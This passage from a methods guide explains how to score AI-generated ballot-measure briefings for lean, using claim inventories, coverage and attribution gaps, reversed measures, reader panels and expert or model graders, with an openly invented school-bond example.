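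The tester should also record a lean towards yes or no separately from a partisan one. On California's November 2026 ballot, for example, the billionaire tax, Proposition 40, appealed mainly to the left, and the voter identification measure, Proposition 39, mainly to the right. If an explainer gave two more arguments against each measure than for it, its average partisan lean would be zero, because one briefing would hurt the left and the other would hurt the right, even though both favoured no. If the sample contained only measures like Proposition 40, the same explainer would look conservative.

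Finally, the tester should leave web search on when testing a general chatbot. In April, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of a set of questions about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. A briefing may lean because the model chose its words badly or because its search returned three pages from the No campaign and one from the Yes campaign. Both affect voters, but the remedies differ, so the tester should save the pages the model retrieved along with the briefing. Rerunning the request with the official voter guide as the only source would help show how much of the lean came from the search.

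## Scoring the content and wording of a briefing

A tester scoring a briefing has to turn a few hundred words of prose into numbers that someone else could reproduce. Much of the work comes before anyone reads the briefing, because scoring its omissions requires a list of what it could have included.

The school bond can serve as an example again. Everything about it here is invented, including the campaigns' claims and the briefing.

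### Listing each side's claims

The tester starts by listing each reason the official arguments give for voting yes or no. Campaigns choose the reasons they expect to win votes, so the tester should add claims from the official analysis, news coverage and groups that had no space in the guide. Proposition 33's opponents were so varied that a list based on one official argument could easily miss some of their reasons.

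The tester then merges duplicate claims. One workable rule is to merge two claims if any evidence against one would count equally against the other. Under this rule, "roofs are leaking" and "buildings let in rain" are the same claim. "The state would repay $18 billion" and "repayments would squeeze other services" are separate, because the first could be true and the second false.

Some items will remain in dispute. One campaign may say that a claim is too minor to list, or that the other side never made it. The tester should record these items and calculate the scores with and without them. Here is an inventory for the bond, with the claims that the invented briefing includes.

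| Side | Claim | Kind | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Many classrooms have leaking roofs or broken heating | Fact | Yes |
| Yes | Repairs would make schools safer | Prediction | Yes |
| Yes | Waiting would make repairs more expensive | Prediction | Yes |
| Yes | Tax rates would not rise | Legal effect | Yes |
| Yes | Poor districts cannot afford repairs alone | Fact | Yes |
| Yes | The work would create construction jobs | Prediction | Yes |
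| Yes | Auditors would check the spending and publish the results | Legal effect | No |
| Yes | Future taxpayers should share the cost | Value | No |
| No | The state would repay $18 billion | Fact | Yes |
| No | Repayments would squeeze other services | Prediction | Yes |
| No | The state already has too much debt | Value | Yes |
| No | Money from the last school bond is unspent | Fact | No |
| No | Enrolment is falling, so some repaired schools may close | Prediction | No |
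| No | Wealthy districts would get most of the money | Prediction | No |

If a language model drafts the inventory, the draft may have the same gaps as the briefing. *DOCKET* (2026) compares the claims that models and people make in comments on proposed American regulations. About 60% of the models' claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's claims, and 0.8% of the models' claims came from personal experience. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model tested represented the views of people who considered themselves a minority less well than other views. If a model omits tenants' experiences from both the inventory and the briefing, the omission will not lower the briefing's coverage score. A person should therefore read the original arguments and add whatever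 the draft left out.

### Marking what the briefing includes

The tester marks whether the briefing states each claim correctly, misstates it or omits it. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) used a more detailed version of this method on summaries of legal opinions and scientific articles. A model broke each important argument into small factual statements, then marked each statement as covered, missing or wrong. An argument's score is the share of its statements that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average across arguments.

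This two-step average is useful for ballot measures too. If the briefing mentions the leaking roofs but not the broken heating, it gets half a point for that claim. Breaking the claim into five smaller statements would make the marking finer without giving the claim more weight in the total.

Elaraby and Litman also found that omissions were far more common than errors. They tested eight fairly small open models on 1,049 Canadian legal cases. The models left out between 28% and 47% of the important facts and got 3% to 6% wrong. On a subset of 100 cases, the best model's summaries scored 0.68, while those by human experts scored 0.99. Leading models might well do better, but a test that looked only for false statements would have missed most of these failures. The models also covered courts' conclusions better than the reasons for them. If briefings follow the same pattern, they may describe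 fairly well what a measure does but leave out why people support or oppose it.

The tester should separately check every statement about the measure, including statements that are not in the inventory. Checking a legal effect requires finding the clause responsible and any other statute involved. Fiscal figures can be checked against the official estimate. A wrong statement should not count as coverage. If the briefing gives the total repayment as $10 billion, the tester marks the claim as wrong and notes that the error helps the yes side.

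Standard text-similarity measures are a poor substitute for this work. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.62. An explainer could therefore attribute the opponents' main argument to the supporters and still get a good similarity score.

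### Calculating the coverage gap

The share of a side's claims that a briefing includes is its recall for that side. The coverage gap is the difference between the two sides' recall:

Coverage gap = (yes claims included ÷ yes claims in the inventory) − (no claims included ÷ no claims in the inventory)

The invented briefing includes 6 of the 8 yes claims and 3 of the 6 no claims. Its recall is 0.75 for yes and 0.50 for no, so the gap is 0.25. The gap is positive when a briefing covers more of the yes side's case and negative when it covers more of the no side's.

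A simpler measure, the raw count index, compares the number of yes and no claims in the briefing without using the inventory. For a briefing with six yes claims and three no claims, it is (6 − 3) ÷ (6 + 3), or 0.33. The two measures can differ in direction as well as size. A briefing with four claims from each side has a raw count index of zero, but it covers half of the yes claims in the inventory and two-thirds of the no claims, for a gap of −0.17. A briefing with all 14 claims has a gap of zero and a raw count index of 0.14.

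The coverage gap is a better measure when one side has more to say. But it depends on the inventory of claims, and reasonable people could divide the claims differently. The next table shows the effect of making one change at a time.

| Change to the inventory | Yes recall | No recall | Coverage gap | Raw count index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6/8 | 3/6 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Merge the no claims about repayment and other services | 6/8 | 2/5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
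| Merge the no claims about unspent money and enrolment | 6/8 | 3/5 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Split the yes claim about roofs and heating | 7/9 | 3/6 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Split the yes claim about auditors | 6/9 | 3/6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The raw count index changes only if the briefing includes the claims in question, while the coverage gap changes either way. Applying the changes in the third and fifth rows together reduces the gap to 0.07, and applying the other two together raises it to 0.38. The briefing leans towards yes in every version, but the size of the lean is much less certain than a single figure of 0.25 suggests, so a tester should report the range of 0.07 to 0.38.

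Campaigns could also exploit the inventory. If the yes campaign broke its case into 20 small claims, most briefings would omit many of them and seem biased against it. It helps to restrict the inventory to main claims and to set the rule for merging claims before anyone sees a briefing. The tester could also weight claims by importance, though someone would then have to choose the weights.

Length also affects recall, because longer texts contain more claims and so match more of any inventory. *DOCKET* tested this as a possible explanation for its results. Recall is easiest to compare between briefings of similar length. In a short briefing, a single claim can also change recall a lot. If there are only six claims for the "no" side, adding one raises recall by 0.17.

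### Space and order

A briefing can mention every claim and still give one side three paragraphs and the other a list. To measure this, the tester assigns each sentence to the yes case, the no case or the shared description, and compares the number of words for each side:

Space index = (yes words − no words) ÷ (yes words + no words)

If the invented briefing has 180 words of yes arguments and 60 of no arguments, the index is 0.50. This is partly because the briefing has twice as many yes claims as no claims, but the yes claims are also longer, averaging 30 words each compared with 20. Whether the index should be zero depends on the baseline.

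To measure the order of claims, the tester can pair every yes claim with every no claim and calculate how often the yes claim comes first. Six yes claims and three no claims make 18 pairs. If the briefing gives four yes claims, the three no claims, and then the other two yes claims, yes comes first in 12 pairs, or 67%. An even mixture would give about 50%. A briefing that presents one whole case and then the other scores 0% or 100%, so the tester can learn little from the order of one such briefing, but it is worth reporting if an explainer puts the yes case first in 95 of 100 briefings.

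The order of clauses within a sentence also matters. "The bond would repair classrooms, but it would cost $18 billion" emphasizes the cost, while reversing the clauses would emphasize the repairs. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this undercutting by conjunction.

The order of sources can affect what an explainer includes. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in all. They then had another model reconstruct each speech from the summary alone and compared the result with the original. Anthropic's two models represented early speakers best, while two small open models favoured late speakers and often left out those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had the weakest order effect.

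Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect. The models did better when they summarised each speech separately, gathered the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from these summaries, and only then wrote the final text. An explainer could similarly list each side's claims before it writes.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found a smaller effect with a different measure in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). They divided each source text into thirds and counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. Only 5.94% of summaries met this definition. The sources were single interviews and product reviews of at most about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and the models were small or old. The figure may therefore be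 a poor guide to how a chatbot summarizes five long web pages.

Official guides usually print one side's argument before the other's. A tester can give the explainer the same documents in both orders and see whether the coverage gap changes. If it does, part of the lean comes from document order, which the developer can fix without retraining the model.

### Loaded terms and attribution

Before reading any briefings, the tester should list the terms the campaigns dispute, along with each side's preferred word and a plainer alternative. For the bond, the yes campaign might say "investment" and the no campaign "debt burden", while "borrowing" is fairly neutral. The tester then counts how often the briefing uses each side's terms in its own voice. A quotation attributed to a campaign shouldn't count, because the reader can see whose word it is.

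Checking a briefing against a list of words will miss subtler kinds of slant. Phan and colleagues describe 38 techniques that can slant a text, grouped into seven categories: selection of information, emphasis, word choice, causes and blame, sources, deflection, and standards of proof. For example, "the impact of the failed policy" assumes that the policy failed. They intend the list as a guide to describing bias and do not require graders to check all 38. For briefings, it is probably better to score a few techniques carefully, because some, such as implying a connection by placing two facts together, depend heavily on the grader's interpretation.

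Attribution should be scored separately. Suppose the invented briefing says that repairs "would make schools safer", then adds that opponents "claim" repayments would leave less money for other services. Both are predictions, but the briefing presents the first as fact and the second as one side's opinion. Phan and colleagues note that verbs such as "stated" and "noted" lend support to a speaker, while "claimed" and "insisted" cast doubt. Hedging one side's claims more heavily has a similar effect.

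To calculate the attribution gap, the tester takes the share of the yes side's included claims that the briefing states as fact and subtracts the no side's share. If the briefing states all six yes claims as fact but only one of the three no claims, the gap is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. This overstates the problem, because one of the no claims, that the state has too much debt, is a value judgement that a good briefing should attribute to someone.

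Comparing claims of the same kind fixes this. The briefing states all three yes predictions as fact but attributes its only no prediction. This asymmetry is clear but rests on only four claims, so the tester would need more briefings to know whether the explainer does this regularly. If good research supports one prediction and nothing supports the other, treating them differently may be correct. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), which describes the evaluation method of the company Forum AI, lists both asymmetric attribution and false equivalence between strong and weak claims as faults, and overcorrecting for one can lead to the other.

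### Swapping terms

Readers may disagree about whether a term is loaded, and one who dislikes debt may think "debt burden" is simply accurate. Substitution tests help with such disagreements by changing one thing and checking whether the treatment changes equally in both directions. Goldfarb and colleagues attach substitution or removal tests to their neutrality rules, with examples that pass and fail. In a removal test, a tester could delete a disputed word from a briefing and check whether the reader loses any information; if only the tone changes, the word was probably loaded.

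Testers can also swap terms in the request. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. One version of a question might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The researchers scored each answer on a five-point scale of support for one side.

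All ten models moved towards the side whose term the question used. In free-text answers, which resemble briefings more than multiple-choice answers do, swapping one side's term for the other's moved the seven open models by 0.27 to 0.92 points and the three closed ones by 0.25 to 0.36. The swap reversed which side the answer favoured in 9.8% of pairs for the open models and 1.2% for the closed ones. With multiple-choice answers included, the figures were 16.9% and 4.2%. The free-text figure for open models is fairly uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model graded the answers.

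Rival terms are rarely exact synonyms, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. "Illegal" describes a legal status and also signals a political view, so a model might reasonably respond to the difference in meaning. This is a bigger problem for ballot measures, because campaigns often choose words that emphasise different effects. "School repair bond" and "$10 billion debt measure" are both fair names for the invented proposal, and someone who uses the second probably wants to know more about repayment.

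The tester should therefore include a neutral request and measure how far each side's wording moves the coverage gap from the neutral result. If "school repair bond" raises the gap by 0.20 and "debt measure" lowers it by 0.20, the explainer is at fault for following the user's wording, but it treats both sides alike. If the first phrase raises the gap by 0.20 and the second has no effect, the explainer follows only one side's wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found an imbalance of this kind. Averaged over changes in terms and premises, wording from the side they labelled "pro" moved answers by 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording from the other side moved them by 0.23.

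### Reversing the measure

A more demanding test reverses what the measure would do. The original bond measure would let the state borrow $10 billion, while the reversed version would cancel a $10 billion bond that the legislature had already approved. Arguments for the bond then support a no vote, and arguments against it support a yes vote.

Comparing the two briefings helps separate a lean towards yes from a lean towards the bond. The original briefing had a coverage gap of 0.25. Suppose the briefing on the mirror measure includes 3 of the 6 claims for cancelling the bond and 5 of the 8 against. Its gap is 0.50 − 0.625, or −0.125. Then:

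Lean towards yes = (0.25 + (−0.125)) ÷ 2 = 0.06

Lean towards the bond = (0.25 − (−0.125)) ÷ 2 = 0.19

So most of the original gap came from favouring the bond, and only a little from favouring a yes vote. An explainer that favoured yes whatever the subject would have a gap of about 0.25 on both measures. The calculation assumes that the two leans add together and that the two inventories mirror each other.

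The second assumption will never be completely true. For example, cancelling an approved bond might waste money the state had already spent on planning, and no equivalent argument applies to the original measure. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two ways of reversing a question, changing a single verb (such as "approve" to "oppose") and rewriting the whole question, and concludes that neither produces a perfect logical opposite. Trying both methods would show whether the result depends on how the tester reversed the measure.

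Another problem with asking the explainer for a yes or no verdict is that models may favor one answer regardless of the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, examined answers to 37,975 variations of questions. The models tended to answer no in English, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), whereas people tend to agree with survey questions. Barmettler found two models that voted no on most Swiss measures. A reversal test should therefore score the text of the briefing rather than ask for a vote.

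The source documents have to change along with the measure. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes a model that predicted too many votes in favour of proposals. About 67% of the speeches it had received as background supported the proposal, by the model's own classification. When the researchers substituted counterfactual speeches, the predictions tilted slightly against proposals instead. Much of the apparent preference for yes had come from the speeches. For an invented measure, the tester has to write matching arguments for both versions and turn web search off.

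Phan and colleagues used a looser kind of reversal. They compared answers about 50 pairs of political subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and had a model grade how evenly each pair was treated. This method can reveal double standards, but some of the pairs are questionable. For example, one pair is empathy and logic, and fair accounts of the two need not resemble each other. A ballot measure and its reverse are much more comparable because they concern the same money and the same schools.

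### How often summaries change the slant

Studies of news summaries give some idea of how often models introduce framing that a tester would need to catch. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) analysed 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three models voted on whether each summary imposed an interpretation on the facts. One summary, for example, turned an article about a study of mislabelled meat into a story about South Africa being hit by "a growing scandal".

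The researchers used 320 expert labels to correct for the model graders' mistakes. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the graders' "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the graders had labelled "not framed". Each summary therefore counted as 0.778 or 0.163 towards a system's framing rate. Political news had the most framing. Human-written summaries of political news had a framing rate of about 53%, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it.

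This correction also keeps every system's score between 16% and 78%, so real differences between systems may be larger than the reported ones. Framing is also harder to avoid in a one-sentence summary than in a briefing with room for both sides. For ballot measures, the main weakness is that the labels do not record which side the framing favours. If all of an explainer's briefings contained framing, the labels would not show whether it always favoured yes or could favour yes half the time and no the other half.

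Alessa and colleagues found that 21.86% of summaries had a different sentiment from their source. In news interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral (9% to 13% of summaries, depending on the model) and from neutral to negative (7% to 9%). These changes partly cancel out, so the average tone would have changed much less than the tone of individual summaries. Sentiment is also a bad proxy for which side a summary favours, because a gloomy description of school buildings helps supporters of a school bond, while a gloomy description of state debt helps its opponents.

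Models can also change the vocabulary of their sources. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) compares model-written headlines with the originals and reports that the word "migrant" became less common across the models. A tester who has saved an explainer's sources can make the same comparison to see whether a loaded word came from a campaign's website or from the model.

Labelling whole texts as left, centre or right works poorly. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 12,000 news articles, a third from each category. The best model matched the reference labels 48% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models then summarised 1,000 other articles, sometimes with instructions to lean left or right. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to lean right, Gemini 3 Pro, the only grader, labelled 61% of its summaries as right-leaning.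 Across models, when Gemini's label didn't match the requested lean, it was usually centre.

Either the models failed to write slanted summaries or the grader failed to recognise them, and the design can't show which happened. In both cases, a "centre" label is weak evidence that a briefing is neutral. Counting claims and attributions is slower, but it at least shows which sentences produced the score.

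### Why a profile is safer than one score

Developers and journalists will want a single number, but averaging the scores lets faults in opposite directions cancel out. Here are the scores of two more invented briefings, with positive numbers favouring yes.

| Score | Briefing A | Briefing B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Space index | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Attribution gap | −0.50 | 0.00 |
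| Average | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Briefing A covers more of the yes case at greater length, but it attributes many of that side's claims to supporters while stating opponents' claims as fact. Briefing B has no serious fault, yet the two briefings have the same average score. The tester has no reason to assume that A's faults would also cancel out in readers' minds, though they might. A reader might remember the number of arguments and forget who made them.

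Phan and colleagues found offsetting changes when they added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7. The model's score for treating paired subjects in the same tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, as many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful. The average of the two scores barely moved, from 51.8% to 51.6%, so anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that the instructions did almost nothing.

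One fault can also hide another before any scores are averaged. In the European Parliament study, summaries by Anthropic's models included more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, showed a similar difference only after the step-by-step method had reduced its order effect. Until then, its summaries had left out so many speakers that the researchers could not detect any difference between parties. An explainer that omits nearly everything may likewise have a coverage gap close to zero, so the tester should report both sides' recall along with the gap.

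Other researchers already separate some of these scores. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) includes a form for rating summaries of court decisions, with separate questions on how well a summary covers the legal reasoning and whether it seems favourable to one party. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores summaries of legislative debates from 1 to 5 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and political neutrality. Its neutrality score measures whether the summary endorses partisan views, and its coverage score does not distinguish between sides. A summary that left out half of one side's arguments without endorsing anything could therefore lose marks for coverage and still count as neutral. For a ballot measure, scoring coverage separately for each side matters more than adding further categories.

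Goldfarb and colleagues accept that neutrality has no single numerical definition, but they still reach a yes-or-no verdict by having graders answer a series of questions that depend on the type of request. A tester could also reach a verdict by setting a limit for each score in advance and failing any briefing that exceeds one. With a limit of 0.20 in either direction, briefing A would fail on all three scores and briefing B would pass. The limit is arbitrary, but checking each score separately prevents one fault from offsetting another, as can happen in an average.

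## People and models as judges of neutrality

Every score in a briefing's profile depends on judgements, such as whether a vague sentence about repayment counts as the $18 billion claim, whether "debt burden" is loaded, and whether a coverage gap of 0.25 is enough to call a briefing unfair. A tester can give these decisions to ordinary voters, experts or another language model. These judges make different mistakes, some of which are hard to see in the results.

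### Asking readers which way an answer leans

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans which way the answers leaned. Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Each participant made 18 evaluations, for a total of 180,126.

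Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw a weaker slant in the models of seven. Readers rated Google's models the least slanted and the slant of OpenAI's models about four times as large.

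One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw its answer as left-leaning. The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. A Google model then gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that states remain divided. Readers thought answers given under this instruction were less slanted and of higher quality, and they were more willing to use the models that wrote them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

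The neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so readers may have been responding partly to this wording. Ending the invented briefing on the school bond with a sentence that calls the bond a complex issue with good arguments on both sides would not change its coverage, which includes six of the eight yes claims and only three of the six no claims. A tester can measure the effect of such a sentence by adding it to half the copies of a briefing and comparing how fair readers rate the two versions.

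Hall told Harrison that users may consider factually incorrect statements neutral and correct ones biased. This matters less for the death penalty question, which is mostly about values, than it would for a ballot measure. Supporters of the school bond might well see bias in a briefing that includes the $18 billion repayment. A developer who revised the briefing until supporters stopped complaining could remove its most useful number.

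### The hostile media effect

Partisans tend to see bias against their own side even in balanced coverage. In 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment in which pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Feroz and Kunst (2026) note in *Can AI Debias the News?* that it has held up across topics, media formats and countries.

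The effect makes it risky to average the two sides' ratings. Suppose readers rate a briefing from −3 (strongly favours no) to +3 (strongly favours yes), and each side's hostility shifts its ratings by a fixed amount:

Yes voters' rating = actual lean − yes voters' hostility

No voters' rating = actual lean + no voters' hostility

If the actual lean is 0.5 and both sides' hostility is 1, yes voters give ratings of −0.5, no voters give 1.5, and the average is 0.5, which is correct. But if yes voters' hostility is 2, they give −1.5 and the average falls to zero, hiding the lean. The same happens if both sides' hostility stays at 1 but the panel has three yes voters for every no voter.

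A tester can fix an unbalanced panel by giving each side equal weight. Unequal hostility is harder to fix because nobody can observe it directly, but comparing briefings helps. If the same readers also rate a second briefing with no lean, yes voters with a hostility of 2 will rate it −2, and no voters with a hostility of 1 will rate it 1. Both groups then rate the first briefing as 0.5 points more favourable to yes than the second. The hostility cancels out as long as it is about the same for both briefings.

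Partisans tend to see bias against their own side, so ratings that go against this tendency are more persuasive. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, Republicans who saw a left-wing slant in a chatbot may have been showing ordinary partisan suspicion, so the ratings of Democrats who saw the same slant are better evidence. Likewise, if people who plan to vote yes on a measure think a briefing favours yes, it probably does.

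Some perceived bias comes from the text rather than the reader. Feroz and Kunst tested whether editing headlines could make conservatives more receptive to MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In their first experiment, 179 Republicans read ten opinion headlines, some in the original wording and some after a language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The change had no effect on how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or on readers' willingness to consider the view presented. In a second experiment, the model changed how each headline framed the issue. Conservatives' ratings rose on all three questions, and liberals did not react against the new versions.

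This suggests that readers of a briefing respond to larger changes of framing but may not notice an occasional loaded word. If a tester replaces "debt burden" with "borrowing", reader ratings may not improve even if the text is fairer. However, the study used opinion headlines from a source that its readers already distrusted, and a single word might matter more in a text that voters expect to be neutral.

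### Requiring approval from both sides

A tester can require each side to approve of a briefing separately, instead of averaging their judgments. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a formal definition of neutrality in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They start with the answers for which any change that raises one side's approval lowers the other's. Among these, the neutral answer is the one with the most nearly equal approval from the two sides, which they call the point of maximum equal approval.

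The first condition matters because an answer can be equally unpopular with both sides. If a chatbot refused to discuss the school bond, supporters and opponents might both rate the refusal 0.2 out of 1. A useful briefing that both sides rated 0.7 would be just as even and much better.

To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control. They adapted ten real Reddit posts on each issue into prompts and generated eight answers to each prompt, 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were default answers, one from each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced answer that had a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The 7,434 participants gave their positions on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows their average agreement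 with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 is strong disagreement and 1 is strong agreement.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
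| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer arguing its own view. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, while no other answer did so on more than 15%. Grok's default answers also received similar approval from both sides, but both liked them less than the balanced ones.

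Balanced answers did much worse on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of an answer taking their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". A rule that let such readers veto a briefing would reward leaving out the other side's arguments.

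Asking participants whether an answer is fair, instead of whether they approve of it, can reduce this problem. When they rated fairness, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than one-sided ones. This could mean that people recognise fairness even in answers they like less. But they also rated one-sided answers favouring their own view as about equally fair, so a high fairness score from one side is weak evidence of neutrality, and the opposing side's score is much more informative.

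In a later round of the reader study, Hall found that people preferred neutral answers. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers much higher in quality when evaluators scored them as unslanted. This seems to conflict with the small preference for one-sided answers in the table. One possible reason is that readers who like an answer are less likely to call it slanted. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning one-sided and balanced answers at random, so their result is probably the better guide.

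The two studies also disagree about Grok, which was the most left-leaning major model in Hall's late summer 2025 round. Stray and colleagues tested a later version and asked about approval rather than slant, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. Updated models need new ratings, but Hall told Harrison that large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly.

Stray and colleagues' data also support grouping readers by their expected vote instead of their party, because positions on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the usual liberal–conservative divide. The tester can then set a minimum share of each side that must rate a briefing as fair. Suppose 80% of yes voters and 40% of no voters rate one briefing as fair, while the figures for another are 58% and 60%. The first has the higher average, 60% against 59%, but only the second would pass a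 55% minimum.

Even then, both sides may overlook a missing fact, such as California's cap on rent increases. Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer has to be factual to satisfy people who disagree, because each side will object to the other's falsehoods. They have not tested this, and readers can object only to errors they recognise.

### Experts and the request behind the answer

Experts are more likely to notice a missing rent cap. Forum AI, the company whose audit of election answers appeared in Bloomberg Government, has tried to turn experts' judgement into a procedure that other people and models can follow. In interviews, Goldfarb and colleagues asked experts from intelligence, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and academia to explain their verdicts on particular AI answers. The experts reasoned in a similar order, which the company turned into a flowchart.

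The flowchart begins with the user's request, because the experts concluded that neutrality belongs to the request and the answer together. A one-sided essay for the school bond is a proper answer to "Write the case for the school bond" but a poor one to "Explain the school bond." The rules differ by type of request:

- If the user asks for one side's case, the model should give it, and refusing is a failure of neutrality.
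- If the request contains a false premise or an insulting description, the model should correct it without swinging too far the other way.
- If the user asks what people should do, the model should present the options evenly and not steer.
- If an answer to an open question describes the issue as nuanced, the content has to be genuinely complex.

The last rule addresses answers that only sound balanced. The flowchart ends with a verdict of approximately neutral or not. A separate flowchart classifies the answers that fail as leaning left, right or neither.

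But voters' requests do not always fit one type. Someone who asks "Why would anyone vote for this $18 billion debt?" may want the supporters' reasons or may be expressing an opinion. One expert could treat this as a request for one side's case and another as a loaded question, so they would apply different rules to the same answer.

### What alpha and F1 mean

Goldfarb and colleagues first checked whether two experts who applied the rules separately would reach the same verdicts. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreements with the number expected by chance:

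Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts each judge 100 briefings, and each calls half of them neutral. Random labelling in those proportions would produce about 50 disagreements. If the experts actually disagree on 14, alpha is 1 − 14/50, or 0.72. Now suppose each expert calls 90 of the 100 neutral. Chance would produce about 18 disagreements, so the same 14 would give an alpha of about 0.2. The experts agree on 86% of the briefings in both cases, but in the second they agree little more than chance would predict.

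Forum AI's experts agreed on whether an answer was neutral with an alpha of 0.72, based on about 160 answers. For the direction of the lean, alpha was 0.65, based on about 100 answers. The company had set a minimum of 0.67, so agreement on neutrality met it and agreement on direction narrowly missed it. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 0.83 for neutrality and 0.51 to 0.78 for direction.

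The weaker result matters more for ballot measures, because a tester wants to know which side a briefing helps. Experts might agree more on whether a text favours yes or no than on whether it leans left or right, because the two sides of a ballot measure are clearly defined, but this would need testing with actual briefings.

Forum AI then built an automated judge, a model-based system that applies the same rules, and compared its verdicts with the experts' final ones. It reported an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision and recall. For the neutral label, precision is the share of answers the judge calls neutral that experts also call neutral. Recall is the share of the experts' neutral answers that the judge finds:

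F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A judge that called every answer neutral would have perfect recall on the neutral ones, but its precision would be poor if many answers were slanted, and F1 penalises this. Forum AI's figure is the average of the F1 scores for the neutral and non-neutral labels, weighted by how common each label was, and corresponds to about 22 wrong verdicts on 159 answers. On the direction of lean, the judge scored 0.79 and got about 22 of 99 wrong.

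This is a good result for such a subjective task, but the judge can be no more reliable than the experts' labels. When the two experts disagreed, a senior expert usually decided. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have reached different verdicts, and that a single final label hides ambiguity.

Forum AI builds evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that they work. It keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train models to do well on them, but this also makes the results harder to check. The paper argues that models judge much better with expert guidance. The comparison behind this claim covers only the quality of cited sources, where the expert-guided judge was much better at spotting bad ones. Nobody ran the same comparison for neutrality. Hall is an author of both this paper and the reader study, so their teams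 overlap.

### What agreement between model graders means

Most AI companies use model graders because they are fast and cheap. Anthropic checked the grader in its paired-prompts test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time, so Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people.

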